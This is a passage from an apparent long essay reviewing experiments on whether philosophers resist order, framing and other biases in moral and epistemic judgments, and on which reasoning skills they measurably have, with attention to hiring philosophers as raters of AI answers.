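The ethicists may also have been an unrepresentative sample. They were volunteers, and Peter Singer and Daniel Dennett were among those who shared the call for participants on Twitter. Singer is probably the best-known living utilitarian, so his followers may include unusually many ethicists who would tell Carl to make the noises however the claim was worded. In that case, some of the advantage in Focus would come from these ethicists' moral theory.

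Horvath and Wiegmann call their result "cold comfort" for the expertise defence, even though it was more favourable to philosophers than earlier results. Nobody could have worked out without experiments which biases ethicists would resist. They think the findings suggest, at best, a piecemeal defence, which would claim an advantage only for particular biases in particular circumstances, and only once experiments had shown it. A developer who wants to know whether ethicists hired as raters resist a particular bias will likewise have to test them for it.

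### Irrelevant options

Wiegmann, Horvath and Meyer (2020), in *Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options*, tested a claim by the philosopher Peter Unger. Most laypeople and ethicists think it is wrong to push a heavy person in front of a train to save five others. Unger argued in the 1990s that they would change their minds if the dilemma also contained irrelevant options. The researchers gave the dilemma to both groups and found that the extra options raised the ratings for pushing, and that ethicists were no less susceptible than laypeople.

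The extra options are irrelevant in the sense that they give the bystander no reason to think better of pushing. What she ought to do does depend on what else she can do. If she could also stop the train by pulling a brake, for example, pushing would be much worse. But a new option can only give her another reason not to push, because it doesn't change what happens if she pushes or if she does nothing. Some participants may have rated pushing higher because it looked good compared with the new options. That would be a natural way to use a rating scale, but it would make the rating a poor guide to whether pushing is wrong.

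The experiment's main weakness is that it used a single dilemma, which ethicists know very well. Rini argues in *How not to test for philosophical expertise* that familiar cases are a problem for all these comparisons between philosophers and laypeople. A philosopher who recognizes the case may recall a position she worked out years ago, while a layperson has to think about it for the first time, so the two are not doing the same task. Rini concludes that the findings do not threaten philosophical expertise.

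Rini's objection weakens the claim that philosophers are no better than laypeople at judging new cases. It doesn't explain as well why the philosophers' own ratings changed, because someone recalling a settled position should give the same answer whatever the other options are. Familiarity also explains little of the pattern in the five-bias experiment. Ethicists seemed to do better than laypeople both in Focus, which uses an unfamiliar scenario about a shark, and in Prospect, which uses the best-known framing of the five.

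This bias could affect raters who see several AI answers at once. A weak third answer might change a philosopher's preference between the other two if it resembled one of them and made that one look better. But the experiment tested verdicts on a dilemma, so it is only a reason to check whether the bias also affects ratings of AI answers.

### Actors and observers

Tobia and colleagues reported an odder result. Philosophers' and students' judgments shifted in opposite directions when a story was about "you" rather than someone else. The study used two stories, each in both versions. One was Bernard Williams's case of Jim, a visitor to a South American town who finds soldiers about to shoot twenty people. The captain will let the others go if Jim kills one of the twenty himself. Participants said whether Jim (or "you") had a moral obligation to shoot. The other story was a version of Switch,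 and participants said whether throwing the switch was morally permissible.

The table shows the percentage who answered yes.

| Case | Group | "You" version | Other-person version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jim: is shooting obligatory? | 40 students | 19% | 53% |
| Jim: is shooting obligatory? | 62 philosophers | 36% | 9% |
| Switch: is it permissible? | Students in an earlier study | 65% | 90% |
| Switch: is it permissible? | 49 philosophers | 89% | 64% |

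Philosophers were more willing to approve of the killing when they imagined doing it themselves than when someone else did it. Students showed the opposite pattern. This suggests that philosophers had not simply learned to ignore who was acting, since they would then have answered the two versions similarly.

Tobia and colleagues consider whether the difference might be legitimate because philosophers trust their own motives more than those of a stranger called Jim or John. They reply that this would help the expertise defence only if philosophers do believe their own motives are more trustworthy and that belief is true. They know of no direct evidence for either point, and they cite research suggesting that ethicists behave no better than other people.

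The small samples are a bigger problem. The philosophers' percentages for Jim fit 10 people out of 28 and 3 out of 34. If those were the counts, two different answers among the ten would have made the difference non-significant. The comparison group was also made up of undergraduates rather than people with a similar education. For Switch, the student figures come from a separate experiment by Thomas Nadelhoffer and Adam Feltz.

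The Perspective scenario was a stronger test of the same bias, and neither ethicists nor laypeople showed it. Horvath and Wiegmann think there is probably no effect in either group, and they mention another failed attempt to replicate it. They are probably right about cases like Switch, but their scenario involved redirecting a threat, so it is weaker evidence about Jim, who has to shoot somebody.

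### A clean smell

In *Cleanliness is Next to Morality, Even for Philosophers*, Tobia, Chapman and Stich (2013) tested whether a clean smell affects moral judgment. They handed out questionnaires to 117 people in the registration queue at a philosophy conference and to 168 students at a university bus stop. They had sprayed some of the questionnaires with Lysol, a scented disinfectant, and the rest with water. Each questionnaire contained eight short stories, most about acts that people might find impure. In one, a man and his girlfriend have sex in his grandmother's bed while he is house-sitting for her. In another, a family scatters their dog's ashes in a sandbox where local children play. Participants rated each act from 1 (not at all wrong) to 7 (totally wrong). Again, some read stories about themselves and others read stories about someone else.

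Overall, philosophers judged the acts much less harshly than students did. The smell of Lysol made students harsher and philosophers more lenient when the stories were about other people, but it had no significant effect on either group when the stories were about the participants themselves.

The smell and the choice of "you" or someone else together accounted for about 13% of the variation in students' scores and 6% in philosophers'. The difference was not statistically significant, and Tobia and colleagues concluded that philosophers were not less influenced. But the confidence intervals ran from 4% to 23% for students and from below zero to 14% for philosophers, so philosophers could still have been much less influenced than students, or not influenced at all.

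Another problem is that the researchers used the clean and control questionnaires in separate sessions, four of each at the conference, to stop the smell from lingering. The people who queued during the Lysol sessions may have differed from the others, or the queue may have been more crowded. The researchers ran the two kinds of session close together to reduce this risk, but their tests treat the 117 philosophers as independent, even though people in the same session experienced the same surroundings. The comparison between "you" and someone else is more reliable, because the researchers randomized the wording within each session.

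In the sessions without Lysol, students were harsher on themselves than on others, while philosophers were harsher on others. This matches the earlier actor-observer result and slightly supports it, though two of the same researchers ran both studies. In the sessions with Lysol, philosophers were harsher on themselves than on others.

It is doubtful whether smells and other cleanliness cues have such effects. Some of the earlier studies that the researchers cite found that cleanliness makes people more lenient, and others that it makes them harsher. In this experiment it apparently did both. The researchers suggest explanations, for instance that students respond more to purity and philosophers to harm or justice, but they thought of these after seeing the results and could have explained the opposite pattern in a similar way. Lee and Schwarz (2020), in *Grounded procedures*, accept that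 experiments have linked physical cleansing to various psychological effects, but they begin by asking how robust the links are. The Lysol experiment should be given little weight until someone repeats it with more philosophers, and with clean and control questionnaires in the same sessions.

### Personality and language

Extraverts are more likely than introverts to give the compatibilist answer that people can be free and morally responsible even if earlier causes determine everything they do. This is a worry for anyone who treats such answers as evidence about free will. In *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011) found that expertise in the free will debate did not remove the influence of extraversion.

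They measured expertise with a validated test of what people knew about the debate. This improves on asking people whether they are experts, as Schwitzgebel and Cushman did, since some people may overrate themselves. But they conclude only that expertise does not eliminate the influence, which might still be smaller among experts.

The finding also differs from an order effect because people can't be randomly assigned to be extraverts, so something else that goes with extraversion could be responsible. It suggests that which philosophers a developer hires could affect the answers. It doesn't show that any philosopher's verdict is unstable, since an extravert might give the same compatibilist answer every time. If extraverts were more likely to volunteer as raters, no amount of averaging would remove their shared leaning, whereas randomly varying the order of the cases would at least balance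 out an order effect.

Native language may matter in a similar way. Tobia and colleagues cite a draft by Krist Vaesen and Martin Peterson in which it appeared to influence the intuitions of both philosophers and other people. The same caution applies, because people with different native languages usually differ in other ways, including where they studied.

### Judgments about knowledge

Outside ethics, there is better evidence that training helps. The two researchers who wrote the shark case had earlier given stories about knowledge to laypeople and to epistemologists, the philosophers who specialize in that subject. In one story, 34% of laypeople agreed that a girl knew the outcome of a coin flip, compared with only 4% of epistemologists. To check whether the order of the stories had caused the laypeople's answers, the researchers gave 178 more laypeople a single version each, and 36% agreed.

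The epistemologists seem to have been right. If the girl was only guessing, she didn't know, according to almost every theory of knowledge. Perhaps some laypeople used "know" in its common sense of feeling sure, while epistemologists have learned to distinguish feeling sure from knowing. Ludwig expected philosophical training to have roughly this effect.

In the same experiments, epistemologists' answers also conflicted with a view they are reported to share. In a well-known case, Henry looks at a real barn and believes that it is one, unaware that the area is full of fake barns that look just like it from the road. Reference works report broad agreement among epistemologists that Henry doesn't know he is looking at a barn, because he could so easily have been wrong. Yet when the researchers used similar cases, about a sculpture and about banknotes, both epistemologists and laypeople tended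 to say that the person did know. Another team's results were mostly the same, although its experts were less inclined than laypeople to say that the person knew.

These epistemologists may have been right about the cases, in which case the reported consensus is mistaken or is not really a consensus. Either way, the result makes it harder to measure expertise by agreement with accepted verdicts. A rater who marked down an essay for saying that Henry knows would be following the textbook, but many of her colleagues might disagree with her.

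Schindler and Saint-Germier (2022), in *Philosophical Expertise Put to the Test*, distinguish two versions of the expertise defence. On the usual version, experts are immune to the factors that distort laypeople's judgments. On the "informed experts" version, philosophers' judgments could be preferable even if the same factors affect them just as much. Suppose 95% of philosophers and 65% of laypeople would normally answer a question correctly, and a misleading phrase makes 10% of each group switch from the right answer to the wrong one. The phrase affects both groups equally, but 85% of philosophers still answer correctly, compared with 55% of laypeople.

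Their experiment compared how 484 people, some philosophers and some not, judged thought experiments, and they report that the results support the informed version. This is plausible for something like the coin flip, where there is a fairly clear mistake to avoid. When there isn't, it is difficult to decide which judgments are preferable. Philosophers learn the standard verdicts as students, so agreement with those verdicts may show that they remember their training without showing that it was right.

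### Results across the studies

None of these studies clearly shows philosophers doing worse than their comparison group. The opposite shifts in two of the experiments are hard to call better or worse, because any shift caused by an irrelevant factor is a mistake. The table includes the earlier results on order and wording.

| Factor or case | Philosophers' performance | Main reason for caution |
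|---|---|---|
| Order of trolley cases | No clear difference | A moderate advantage could have gone undetected |
| Disease problem, 2015 | Same | The sample was from the United States only |
| Disease framing in Prospect | Better, though still biased | Conflicts with the 2015 result |
| "Saved" or "killed" in Focus | Better | Not significant after correction |
| Accounting and Decoy | No clear difference | Borderline effects in both groups |
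| Irrelevant options | No better | A single, familiar dilemma |
| Actor or observer, small studies | Opposite shift | Few participants; a larger test found no effect |
| Clean smell | Opposite shift | Separate sessions; doubtful replicability |
| Extraversion and free will | Influence remained | A correlation, with no random assignment |
| Knowledge of a coin flip | Better | One type of case |
| Cases like Henry's barn | Similar | No agreed right answer |
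| Thought experiments in the "informed experts" study | Better | Depends on which judgments count as preferable |

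## Whether shifting verdicts show unreliable judgment

The experiments on order and wording support a sceptical argument about moral judgment. Applied to philosophers, it goes like this:

1. Philosophers' verdicts on some cases vary with a certain factor, such as which case they read first.
2. The factor has no bearing on whether the verdicts are true.
3. Verdicts that vary with something that has no bearing on their truth are unreliable evidence.
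4. So philosophers' verdicts on these cases are unreliable evidence.

The argument works even if nobody knows which verdict is right. Suppose a philosopher would call flipping the switch wrong if she had just read Push, and permissible if she hadn't. The case is the same both times, so one of the verdicts must be mistaken.

In 2008, the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong defended a version of this argument that covers everyone's moral intuitions. In Demaree-Cotton's summary, he concluded that intuitions exposed to such factors need independent confirmation. A verdict on Push could still be true, and a philosopher could still be entitled to it if she had a further argument for it. But in ethics, that argument will usually rest on verdicts about other cases.

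### Familiar cases and considered judgments

Rini's objection about familiar cases leads her to doubt that the experiments captured the verdicts that philosophers actually rely on. Philosophers who were simply recalling settled views would not have shifted, so she considers four explanations of why some did:

- Some participants were not really experts, or didn't know the cases.
- Some answered too carelessly to notice that they knew them.
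- Some had never formed a view and picked an answer because the questionnaire demanded one. When a survey of professional philosophers allowed other answers, only 48% simply accepted switching or not switching. The rest chose something else, such as leaning one way or denying that there is a fact of the matter.
- Some had formed views, but the views drift over time.

Rini argues that only drift threatens the expertise defence, and only if philosophers fail to notice it. Defenders of philosophical method rely on what John Rawls called considered judgments, which are confident, attentive to the details of the case and stable over time. A philosopher who knows that her verdict on Push wavers would not build a theory on it. Rini also cites a study by Jennifer Cole Wright in which order affected laypeople's verdicts less when they felt confident about them. This suggests that people can tell when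 they are wavering.

In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 experiment, half the participants had to pause and reflect, which makes carelessness a less likely explanation for the shifts. Philosophers who reported familiarity, expertise or a stable opinion shifted no less than the others. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked about participants' opinions on the topic in general, not how sure each philosopher was of each score, so Wright's finding could still hold for philosophers. Rini suggests testing the same philosophers at two different times, recording their confidence and letting them answer "not sure".

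Her defence is more useful to a theorist than to an expert rater. A theorist can set aside a case on which she has no settled view, while a rater usually has to score whatever essay she is given.

### Why the first case affects the second

Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, noticed that laypeople in earlier studies were harsher about an act they would normally accept if they had first read about an unacceptable one, but were not more lenient about an unacceptable act after reading about an acceptable one.

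To test this, the researchers gave 50 people five trolley cases in which one death would save three railway workers. Half started with Push and moved through three intermediate cases to a version of Switch, and the rest read the same cases in reverse. Everyone rated, from 1 to 6, how far they agreed that the man in the story should act. Switch scored 4.1 when it came first and 2.7 when it came last, so most people approved of diverting the train only when they read that case first. Push scored 2.2 in both orders.

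Individual answers showed the same pattern. Of the 20 people who began by rejecting Push, only three approved of a later act. Of the 17 who began by approving of Switch, 11 had changed to disapproval by the time they reached Push. One intermediate case, which people rated slightly negatively on its own, also scored lower after Push. Wiegmann and colleagues therefore revised their rule to require only that the second act be less bad than the first, not that it be acceptable.

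The rule is probably not exact. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's much larger sample, Push did seem slightly less bad after Switch, and an experiment with 25 people in each order could easily miss a shift that small.

Wiegmann and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. People may feel a need to justify forbidding something but not allowing it, so someone who condemns Push may think "you must not kill an innocent person" and then apply the same principle to Switch. Or Push may arouse an aversion that lingers while people read the next case.

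*Sacrificing objects instead of persons* (Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann, 2023) summarizes a third explanation, which Wiegmann and Michael Waldmann proposed in 2014. They suggested that people can see Switch in two ways, much like an ambiguous picture. Flipping the switch starts two separate chains of events, one leading to the rescue of the five and the other to the death of the one. People who read Switch on its own mostly attend to the rescue. Push has a single chain, in which the shove leads to the hiker's death and her death leads to the rescue.

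Someone who has just read Push is therefore thinking about a path from an action to a death. She notices that Switch also contains such a path, so she judges it more harshly. If she reads Switch first, she reaches Push thinking about a path from an action to a rescue that doesn't pass through a death. Push has no such path, so her approval of Switch doesn't carry over.

Wiegmann and Waldmann tested this explanation against the emotional one with a case in which someone saves the five by pushing them off the track, which kills a person further along. If lingering feelings about pushing caused order effects, judgments of this case and Push should have affected each other, but they did not.

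Later results are mixed. Mihailov and colleagues found the usual one-way effect with Push and Switch. They then replaced the people with teacups, so that a toy vehicle would smash five cups unless someone diverted it towards one cup or threw a cup in its way. When they asked what the person should do, seeing either case first affected answers to the other. When they asked whether the person had broken a household rule against breaking cups, order made no difference. The causal structure was the same as in the trolley cases, so the theory does not predict either result. Mihailov and colleagues think people may care less about causal paths when only objects are at stake, but they say they cannot explain the two-way effect.

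### Bias or learning

If Wiegmann and Waldmann are right, Push changes people's verdicts on Switch by drawing attention to a real feature of the case. Flipping the switch does cause a death, and someone who approved of it while thinking only about the five people it saves may have overlooked that. Reading Push first could therefore teach people something about Switch. Philosophers often do this deliberately, leading the reader through similar examples to show that the last is worse than it looked.

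This would weaken the claim that order is irrelevant. Order does not affect whether flipping the switch is wrong, but it could affect how well a person understands the question. People who rated Switch first had not yet learned anything from Push, and Wiegmann and colleagues' program did not let them go back and change their ratings.

But if the learning explanation is right, the two groups should agree once everyone has read both cases, because they will have learned the same things. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's question about the Doctrine of the Double Effect is a rough test of this, since it came after all the cases. In their 2012 paper, philosophers' answers still depended on the order of the cases, which counts against the learning explanation. In their 2015 paper, the answers did not depend on order, but this is only weak support, because the answers would also match if philosophers'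 verdicts on cases didn't influence the principles they endorse.

A better reason to doubt that philosophers were learning is that most of those in the 2015 study already knew the trolley cases, so Push could at most have reminded them that flipping the switch kills someone. A philosopher whose verdict depends on a reminder does not have a settled view. Even if the shift was an improvement, it would support only the verdict she gave after reading both cases, and her verdict on Switch alone would still be poor evidence.

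### Whether "200 people will be saved" means exactly 200

The psychologist David Mandel challenged the claim that wording is irrelevant in the disease problem. He argued that people may naturally read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 people will be saved", and the sentence about deaths the same way. If so, the two wordings do not describe the same facts.

The gamble saves 200 of the 800 people on average. If the safe programme saves at least 200, it is at least as good as the gamble. If at least 600 people die under the safe programme, it saves at most 200 and is at best equal to the gamble. A person who read the sentences this way could sensibly choose the safe programme under the first wording and the gamble under the second.

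Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that if Mandel were right, wording should have had the same effect in the second case participants read, since the sentences were of the same kind, but the difference almost disappeared. They add that since experts presumably know the numbers are meant to be exact, they should have been less affected than non-experts, but they weren't.

The reply about the second case is weak, because a wish to be consistent with the first choice would have hidden a wording effect whether the cause was bias or reading "200" as "at least 200". The point about experts is stronger, because a philosopher who knows the literature on framing has probably seen the two versions side by side, treated as equivalent. Still, few participants claimed this expertise, and adding the word "exactly" to the questionnaire would have ruled out Mandel's reading. Schwitzgebel and Cushman accept that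 there may be other ways to interpret the choices as rational.

Mandel's objection also has limited scope. It concerns sentences with numbers in them, so it does not explain why Switch seems worse after Push.

### How many people would answer differently

Demaree-Cotton accepts that order and wording affect moral judgments but denies that this makes them unreliable. Most of our beliefs come from processes that sometimes go wrong, including eyesight, and we do not reject them all. She therefore replaces Sinnott-Armstrong's premise with a weaker one, that intuitions are unreliable if irrelevant factors such as order and wording are sufficiently likely to determine them. She estimates this likelihood by subtracting one group's percentage from the other's.

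Demaree-Cotton discusses a story by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron about a man who lies to sell a defective car. Participants read versions in which the buyer was a stranger, an acquaintance or a friend. When the stranger came first, 88% judged the lie worse if the buyer was a friend, compared with 66% when the friend came first. Demaree-Cotton infers from this 22-point difference that 78% of people would have given the same answer in either order. Across the studies she reviews, about 80% of judgments would stay the same, which she thinks is too many for the sceptical argument to succeed.

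Her method is sound as a way of finding the smallest number of people who would change. Take the philosophers in the disease problem, of whom 79% chose the gamble under the "die" wording and 32% under the "saved" wording. Each participant's first answer was to only one wording, but we can ask what each would have chosen under the other. There are four possibilities:

| Choice under "die" | Choice under "saved" | Share of philosophers |
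|---|---|---|
| Gamble | Gamble | *a* |
| Gamble | Safe programme | *b* |
| Safe programme | Gamble | *c* |
| Safe programme | Safe programme | *d* |

Because the researchers assigned the wordings at random, both groups should contain roughly the same mix of these four types. The share who choose the gamble is *a* + *b* = 79% under the "die" wording and *a* + *c* = 32% under the "saved" wording. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *b* − *c* = 47%.

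The people whose answer depends on the wording are *b* + *c*, which equals 47% + 2*c*. Since *c* cannot be negative, at least 47% of philosophers would answer differently under the other wording. (With about 240 people in each group, sampling error could move this figure by about 8 points either way.)

The true share is higher if anyone moves in the unusual direction, because each of those people cancels out someone who moves in the usual one. Only 21% chose the safe programme under the "die" wording, so *c* cannot exceed 21%, and the true share could be as high as 89%. Demaree-Cotton assumes that *c* is zero. This is plausible for the disease problem, because talk of deaths seems unlikely to make anyone more cautious, but the comparison between groups cannot confirm it. Her 80% is therefore the largest share of judgments that could have stayed the same. Rini's estimate that order affected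 42% of philosophers' answers about the Doctrine of the Double Effect comes from the same subtraction, so it is a minimum.

McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) object in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* to Demaree-Cotton's calculation, partly because it hides differences between people. An average of 20% might mean that everyone has a one-in-five chance of changing their verdict on any question, or that a fifth of people always change and the rest never do. Someone choosing raters could in principle look for the steady ones in the second case but not in the first.

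A direct test is to show the same people both versions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, did this for four types of effect and concluded that the results strengthen the evidence against the reliability of some moral judgments. One difficulty with this method is that people who notice the similarity between the versions may repeat their earlier answer to be consistent.

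People can give the same answer under both wordings and still be wrong. If *c* is zero, 32% of philosophers would choose the gamble under both wordings and 21% would choose the safe programme. If one programme is better, one of these groups is wrong both times.

These results also put an upper limit on how often philosophers were right. If the gamble is the right choice, 79% were right under one wording and 32% under the other, an average of 55.5%. If the safe programme is right, the figures are 21% and 68%, an average of 44.5%. So if each wording is equally common, at least 44.5% of the answers were wrong, whatever the value of *c*. Sinnott-Armstrong suggested, as an example, that a belief is not justified if its holder should put the chance of error as high as 45%. Philosophers' error rate on this question was almost that high even on the assumption most favourable to them.

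This conclusion does not apply to a philosopher who thinks neither programme is better, as she reasonably might, since both save 200 people on average. She would then make no mistake in choosing either, and the wording would only break a tie. Demaree-Cotton leaves out experiments that ask people to make a choice but not a moral judgment about it.

The disease problem is also an extreme example. McDonald and colleagues combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, on whether moral judgments change when the same outcome is described positively or negatively. They measured effects with *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. The average *d* was 0.50 in experiments that gave each wording to a separate group. Researchers are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, and the average fell to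 0.22 when they corrected for this.

If opinion is evenly divided overall, a *d* of 0.50 corresponds to a difference of about 20 percentage points on a yes-or-no question, and a *d* of 0.22 to about 10. The philosophers' result in the disease problem converts to a *d* of about 1.1, five times the corrected average of 0.22. McDonald and colleagues regard their results as evidence that moral intuitions are less reliable than Demaree-Cotton suggests. But their corrected average implies a smaller difference between groups than her typical figure of 20 points, so they and Demaree-Cotton disagree more about how to interpret such differences than about how large they are.

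Demaree-Cotton is probably right that a typical change of wording leaves most verdicts unchanged. That doesn't show that most verdicts are reliable, because many irrelevant factors can affect the same judgment. If three such factors each independently changed a fifth of verdicts, only about half would be unaffected by all three.

### Small shifts in strength

Many effects are much smaller than the one in the disease problem. In the 2015 study, Push scored 5.5 on the seven-point scale when it came first and 5.2 when it came second. This difference could mean that three people in ten scored it one point lower and everyone else's score stayed the same. A score can move by at most six points, so at least 5% of people must have changed theirs, but there may be nobody who stopped thinking that pushing the hiker is bad.

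Wiegmann and colleagues argue that such differences do not show that intuitions are seriously flawed. They imagine two groups rating Switch on their six-point scale. Everyone in one group gives it a 6. Everyone in the other reads a more brutal description of the death and gives it a 4. The averages are far apart, but everyone still thinks the man should divert the train. Moral questions are usually about whether an act is permissible, so the researchers look for changes in the yes-or-no answer. They also require that virtually no philosopher thinks the factor is morally relevant, and that the effect would occur in the settings where people normally think about morality. By these standards, they found serious flaws in their participants' verdicts on four of the five trolley cases, though not on Push. They still thought it too early to call moral intuitions flawed in general, partly because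 their experiment made people judge each case before seeing the next.

Andow, in *Reliable but not home free?*, replies to Demaree-Cotton that effects on the strength of intuitions are a problem for moral philosophy even if verdicts are fairly stable. This seems right when intuitions conflict. A philosopher who thinks that pushing the hiker is wrong, but also that numbers matter, has to decide which intuition is stronger, and a small shift in strength could change her conclusion. Strength matters even more when philosophers rate essays, because they usually report it directly as a score.

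### Judgments about what counts for and against

Some philosophers think the sceptical argument attacks the wrong kind of judgment. W. D. Ross held that we cannot know what we ought to do all things considered, but that some general principles about reasons are self-evident, such as the principle that harming someone counts against an action. Philip Stratton-Lake suggested that order and wording would not affect judgments about these principles. People who disagree about whether to push the hiker can surely agree that her death counts against it.

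In *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?*, Andow (2017) tested this suggestion on laypeople. In one experiment, 98 people read the original disease problem, with 600 people at risk, and chose a programme. Under the "saved" wording, 66% chose the safe programme, compared with 20% under the wording about deaths. They then said whether certain facts counted for or against each programme. Of those who read that 400 people would "not be saved", 74% agreed that this counted against the safe programme, compared with 92% of those who read that 400 would die. Wording had no significant effect on their answers about the other three facts. The wording therefore changed their choices by 46 percentage points and their judgments about reasons by at most 18.

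Order also had some effect on what people counted as a moral reason. In the experiment with the clearest questions, 93% of people who read Switch first agreed that saving the five was at least one moral reason to act, compared with 75% of those who first read a case like Push. Reading such a case first also lowered agreement that the bystander's death was a reason against acting, from 90% to 78%. This is some evidence against the idea that Push affects judgments about Switch by making people notice the death, because noticing it should have made them more willing to count it as a reason.

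Andow was also surprised by how many people rejected claims that Ross's followers consider obvious. In another of his experiments, about one person in five said the same fact counted for or against acting in one trolley case but not in the other. He concludes only that the burden of proof is now on those who think judgments about reasons are seriously unstable. An 18-point difference on a supposedly self-evident claim is not very reassuring, but it is much smaller than the difference in people's choices in the disease problem.

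Grading an argument is more like making these judgments than giving verdicts on cases. When a philosopher grades the essay that criticizes utilitarianism for approving of killing a bystander, what she read beforehand will probably not affect whether she thinks the killing counts against the theory at all. Deciding how much it counts is harder, and Andow's experiments did not test that.

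## What philosophers are measurably better at

Philosophers do better than most people on several reasoning tasks whose answers, unlike verdicts on Push, can be checked. Grading an argument calls for some of the same skills, such as doubting a first impression and noticing when evidence doesn't support a claim. Philosophical training may have produced these advantages, or people who already had the skills may have been more likely to study philosophy. A developer could hire philosophers in either case, but in the second, other people with the same skills might be equally good raters.

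### First impressions

The Cognitive Reflection Test consists of questions that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the question is how much the ball costs. The right answer is 5 cents, which makes the bat $1.05. Most people first think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

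Jonathan Livengood and colleagues reported in 2010 that people with more philosophical training were less likely to make this kind of mistake. The philosopher Nick Byrd writes in *One Way To Do Philosophy* that, among their 4,000 participants, those with training did up to three times better. In his own study, people who had or were pursuing a philosophy PhD outscored everyone else by a *d* of 0.32. If scores are normally distributed, this means a randomly chosen philosopher would outscore a randomly chosen non-philosopher about 59% of the time. Many of the philosophers still got one or two questions wrong.

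Training probably explains little of this advantage. Prinzing and Vazquez (2024), in *Does Studying Philosophy Make People Better Thinkers?*, gave a four-question version of the test to students in the first week of an introductory philosophy course at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. These students gave more correct answers than any group of US adults in the comparison data, including people with graduate degrees, and less than a week of philosophy is unlikely to have made the difference. The study did not compare them with first-week students in other subjects, so reflective people may have been drawn to a selective university rather than to philosophy.

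Prinzing and Vazquez also reanalysed Byrd's data on reflection, logical reasoning and open-mindedness. Among people with doctorates or professional degrees, philosophers scored no higher than doctors, lawyers and others. But both groups scored near the top of the scales, so a harder test might have separated them.

A developer who screened raters with a reflection test might also slightly change the mix of opinions among them. Byrd found that philosophers who gave more of the tempting wrong answers on such a test were less likely to pull the switch in the trolley problem and more likely to lean towards belief in God, though both effects were small (*d* of about 0.15). In a later paper, *Great Minds Do Not Think Alike*, he found similar links in a sample of laypeople and philosophers, but most of these links faded when he controlled for other differences between people.

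### Evidence and counterarguments

The psychologist Deanna Kuhn tested skills closer to a rater's work. She interviewed 160 people aged 14 to 69 about why released prisoners return to crime, why children fail at school and what causes unemployment (described in Baron 1992, *The Skills of Argument by Deanna Kuhn*). She asked them for an explanation and evidence for it, then asked what someone who disagreed might say and how they would reply to that person. About half of the answers met her criteria. People often failed by describing how a cause might work instead of giving evidence that it did.

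Kuhn also interviewed five parole officers, five teachers and five philosophers. In *The role of expertise* (1991), she treats the philosophers as experts in reasoning itself. According to Baron, the parole officers and teachers did no better on the subjects they knew from their work, while the philosophers, all graduate students, succeeded on every question.

At the end of the interview, Kuhn presented two pieces of evidence that were essentially useless. One was a story about a single person that mentioned no possible cause. The other was a study of 25 prisoners or pupils, with no comparison group, in which different experts found signs of three different causes. Most people thought the evidence supported their own explanation. The philosophers were the only group in which everyone pointed out that it was useless.

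Baron wondered what they would have said about useful evidence. Someone who dismisses all evidence would also have passed this test, just as a rater who finds fault with every essay will catch all the bad ones but won't help anyone find the good ones.

The sample was also only five people. If just 55% of philosophy graduate students could answer everything successfully, five chosen at random would all do so about 5% of the time (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05). The result therefore suggests that most such students have these skills, but not that nearly all do. Kuhn also did not test the students before they studied philosophy, so the result could reflect selection rather than training. Baron notes that they may have been just as good when they started high school.

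Most of Kuhn's questions asked people to produce arguments, which may be a different skill from evaluating them. In *What Constitutes Skilled Argumentation and How Does it Develop?*, Goldstein, Crowell and Kuhn (2009) tested seventh-graders after a year-long programme that had improved the arguments they produced. They were only modestly better at evaluating arguments than untrained sixth-graders. Adults with years of practice at both may not show the same gap, but a developer would do better to test candidates on grading than to judge them by their publications.

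### Tests before and after college

The best evidence that studying philosophy improves reasoning comes from American university admission tests. Prinzing and Vazquez (2025), in *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers*, used records of 649,511 students at 804 colleges and universities, including 4,843 philosophy majors. The philosophy majors already had an advantage before college, since a student who scored one standard deviation higher on the verbal part of the SAT had 57% higher odds of majoring in philosophy.

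Prinzing and Vazquez therefore adjusted for SAT scores when they compared students' results on tests taken at the end of college. Philosophy majors averaged 573 on the verbal section of the GRE, a graduate school admissions test, while other students averaged 540. On the LSAT, the law school admissions test, philosophy majors averaged 157 and other students 155. Philosophy ranked first of 57 majors on both, but thirtieth on the quantitative section of the GRE.

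The LSAT result is more relevant to grading, because on many of the questions test takers must identify the assumption or the flaw in a short argument, but it is also less certain. The SAT has no section devoted to logic, as Prinzing and Vazquez point out, so the adjustment may not fully remove an advantage in logic that students had before college. It also can't rule out that people drawn to philosophy would have improved faster whatever they studied. Training probably accounts for some of the difference, but nobody knows how much.

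The evidence for individual courses is weaker. Prinzing and Vazquez (2024) cite a meta-analysis of 52 studies, which did not find that philosophy courses improved critical thinking more than other courses did. The meta-analysis found much larger gains from argument mapping, in which students diagram how the claims in an argument support one another.

In one later study, students on a philosophy course built around argument mapping improved more on logic puzzles than students who had wanted to take the course but couldn't enrol. Independent judges also gave their final papers higher marks. Both groups were interested in the course, so self-selection is a less likely explanation. But in another study, students who started with strong critical thinking skills got worse over the semester, so argument mapping may do little for people who are already good at assessing arguments.

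### Misleading word meanings

Philosophers are also better at handling words with several meanings, but this did not protect them from a closely related bias. Daily Nous' *Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases* describes a 2022 study by Eugen Fischer, Paul Engelhardt and Aurélie Herbelot that compared professional philosophers with psychology undergraduates.

Philosophers were better at suppressing one kind of irrelevant inference. A reader's comment on the article gives the example "Jack sees the problems behind him". The sentence makes sense if "sees" means "knows about", as it can here. But it may still seem odd, because "see" usually refers to eyesight and people usually see what is in front of them. Philosophers were no less prone, however, to linguistic salience bias, in which a word's usual meaning influences judgments even though the context calls for a rarer one.

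The bias arises when one meaning of a word is much more common than the others and the case separates features that normally go together. Philosophers' thought experiments often meet both conditions. The researchers concluded that the philosophers' greater skill did not make their judgments appreciably more accurate, even though it seemed well suited to preventing this bias. They cannot say where the skill came from, because the two groups differed in general education and choice of subject as well as in philosophical training.

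### When practice produces skilled judgment

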